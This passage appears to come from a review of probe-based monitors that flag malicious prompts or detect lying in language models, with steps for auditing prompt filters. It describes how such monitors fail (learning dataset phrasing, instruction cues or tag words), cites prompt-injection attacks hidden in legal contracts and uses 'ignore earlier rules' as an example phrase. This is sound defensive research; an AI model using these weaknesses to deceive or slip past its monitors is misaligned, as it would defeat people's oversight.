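Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising a dataset often revealed the label. This cannot be the only cause of the gap, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds. Fomin identified 14 features among the Llama probe's top 50 whose weight depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Other features may have taken their place, or the new datasets may contain unfamiliar attacks.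 Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and seven standard repairs did not close it.

### What probes detect

In *Why Probing-based Malicious Input Detection Fails to Generalize*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether probes respond to harm or to wording. Their probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources as their training data. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84–100%. On two datasets of harmful prompts from new sources, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts.

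The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. After a language model reworded the prompts, the probes correctly passed 83–100% of them. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets, which also helps explain why they missed harmful prompts with different phrasing. They also wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

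Other probes are designed to detect when a language model is lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models. The models answered factual questions either normally or as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the first test, each answer came after the instructions that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the role. In the second, true and false answers both came after the same role-play instructions.

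A third test separated truth from obedience. A model had to give an answer in square brackets, for example, and the correct answer was in round brackets while the wrong one followed the instruction. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Values near zero mean that the probe ranked nearly all the answers the wrong way round:

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
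|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

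The first two probes had mostly learned to recognise the instructions. The last one is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data included true answers that disobeyed an order and false ones that obeyed it, so its perfect score in the third test was expected. Its score of 0.976 on role-play is more informative. Obedience does not explain every failure. The fourth probe did worst in the third test but remained accurate in the second. On another language model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 with the same role-play instructions.

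Researchers also disagree about what these probes should detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement by a model playing a medieval physician as a lie if the model would normally contradict it. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) treats false statements by a model playing a medieval peasant as honest role-play, so a probe that flagged them would be wrong. It found that published deception probes often fired on role-play, sarcasm and translation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. It recommends choosing a probe for a specific kind of deception. An auditor therefore needs a written definition of deception before counting a probe's errors.

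### Auditing a filter

A partial-input baseline for a prompt filter might use just the prompt's length, punctuation and first word. For agents, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* that the average length of an agent's commands alone separated attacks from honest work in one dataset with an AUC of 0.910. The auditor should also try a fixed list of phrases. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested detectors on attacks hidden in legal contracts and found that the number of attacks caught by five text patterns was within two of the number caught by the best neural detector. The patterns raised false alarms on 0.29% of documents.

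For a source-disjoint split, the auditor should hold out a pair of sources, one harmful and one harmless, because the auditor can measure only misses on a harmful source and only false alarms on a harmless one. Six harmful and five harmless sources give 30 such pairs. The auditor should remove near-duplicates shared between sources and set the alarm threshold using only the training sources. If the filter comes from a vendor, the auditor also needs to know which public datasets were used to train it.

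The last check uses pairs of prompts that share a suspicious word but differ in intent, such as a question about ignoring a compiler warning and an instruction to ignore earlier rules. As with vulnerable functions and their patched versions, the auditor counts the pairs in which the filter classifies both correctly. A filter that relies only on the shared word gets no pairs right. If a filter flags 95 of 100 harmful prompts but also flags 60 of their harmless partners, it gets at most 40 pairs right.

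The auditor can replace the word with a synonym and rerun the filter to check whether the word caused the false alarms. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran a similar test on a tag that marks outside content in AgentDojo. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a filter, blocked 74.5% of safe actions when the tag was present and 0.4% when it was absent. But rewording the tag in 32 safe examples lowered the blocking rate by only 16.7 points, so most of the 74-point gap probably came from other differences between the examples. For GPT-5.6 Luna, rewording the tag had no effect on average.

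Language models can give different answers to the same input, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran every version three times and included a control that changed only the spacing. Their new tag also described the content as untrusted, which may have changed its meaning. An auditor should ask people who have not seen the filter's verdicts to confirm that each edit leaves the correct answer unchanged.
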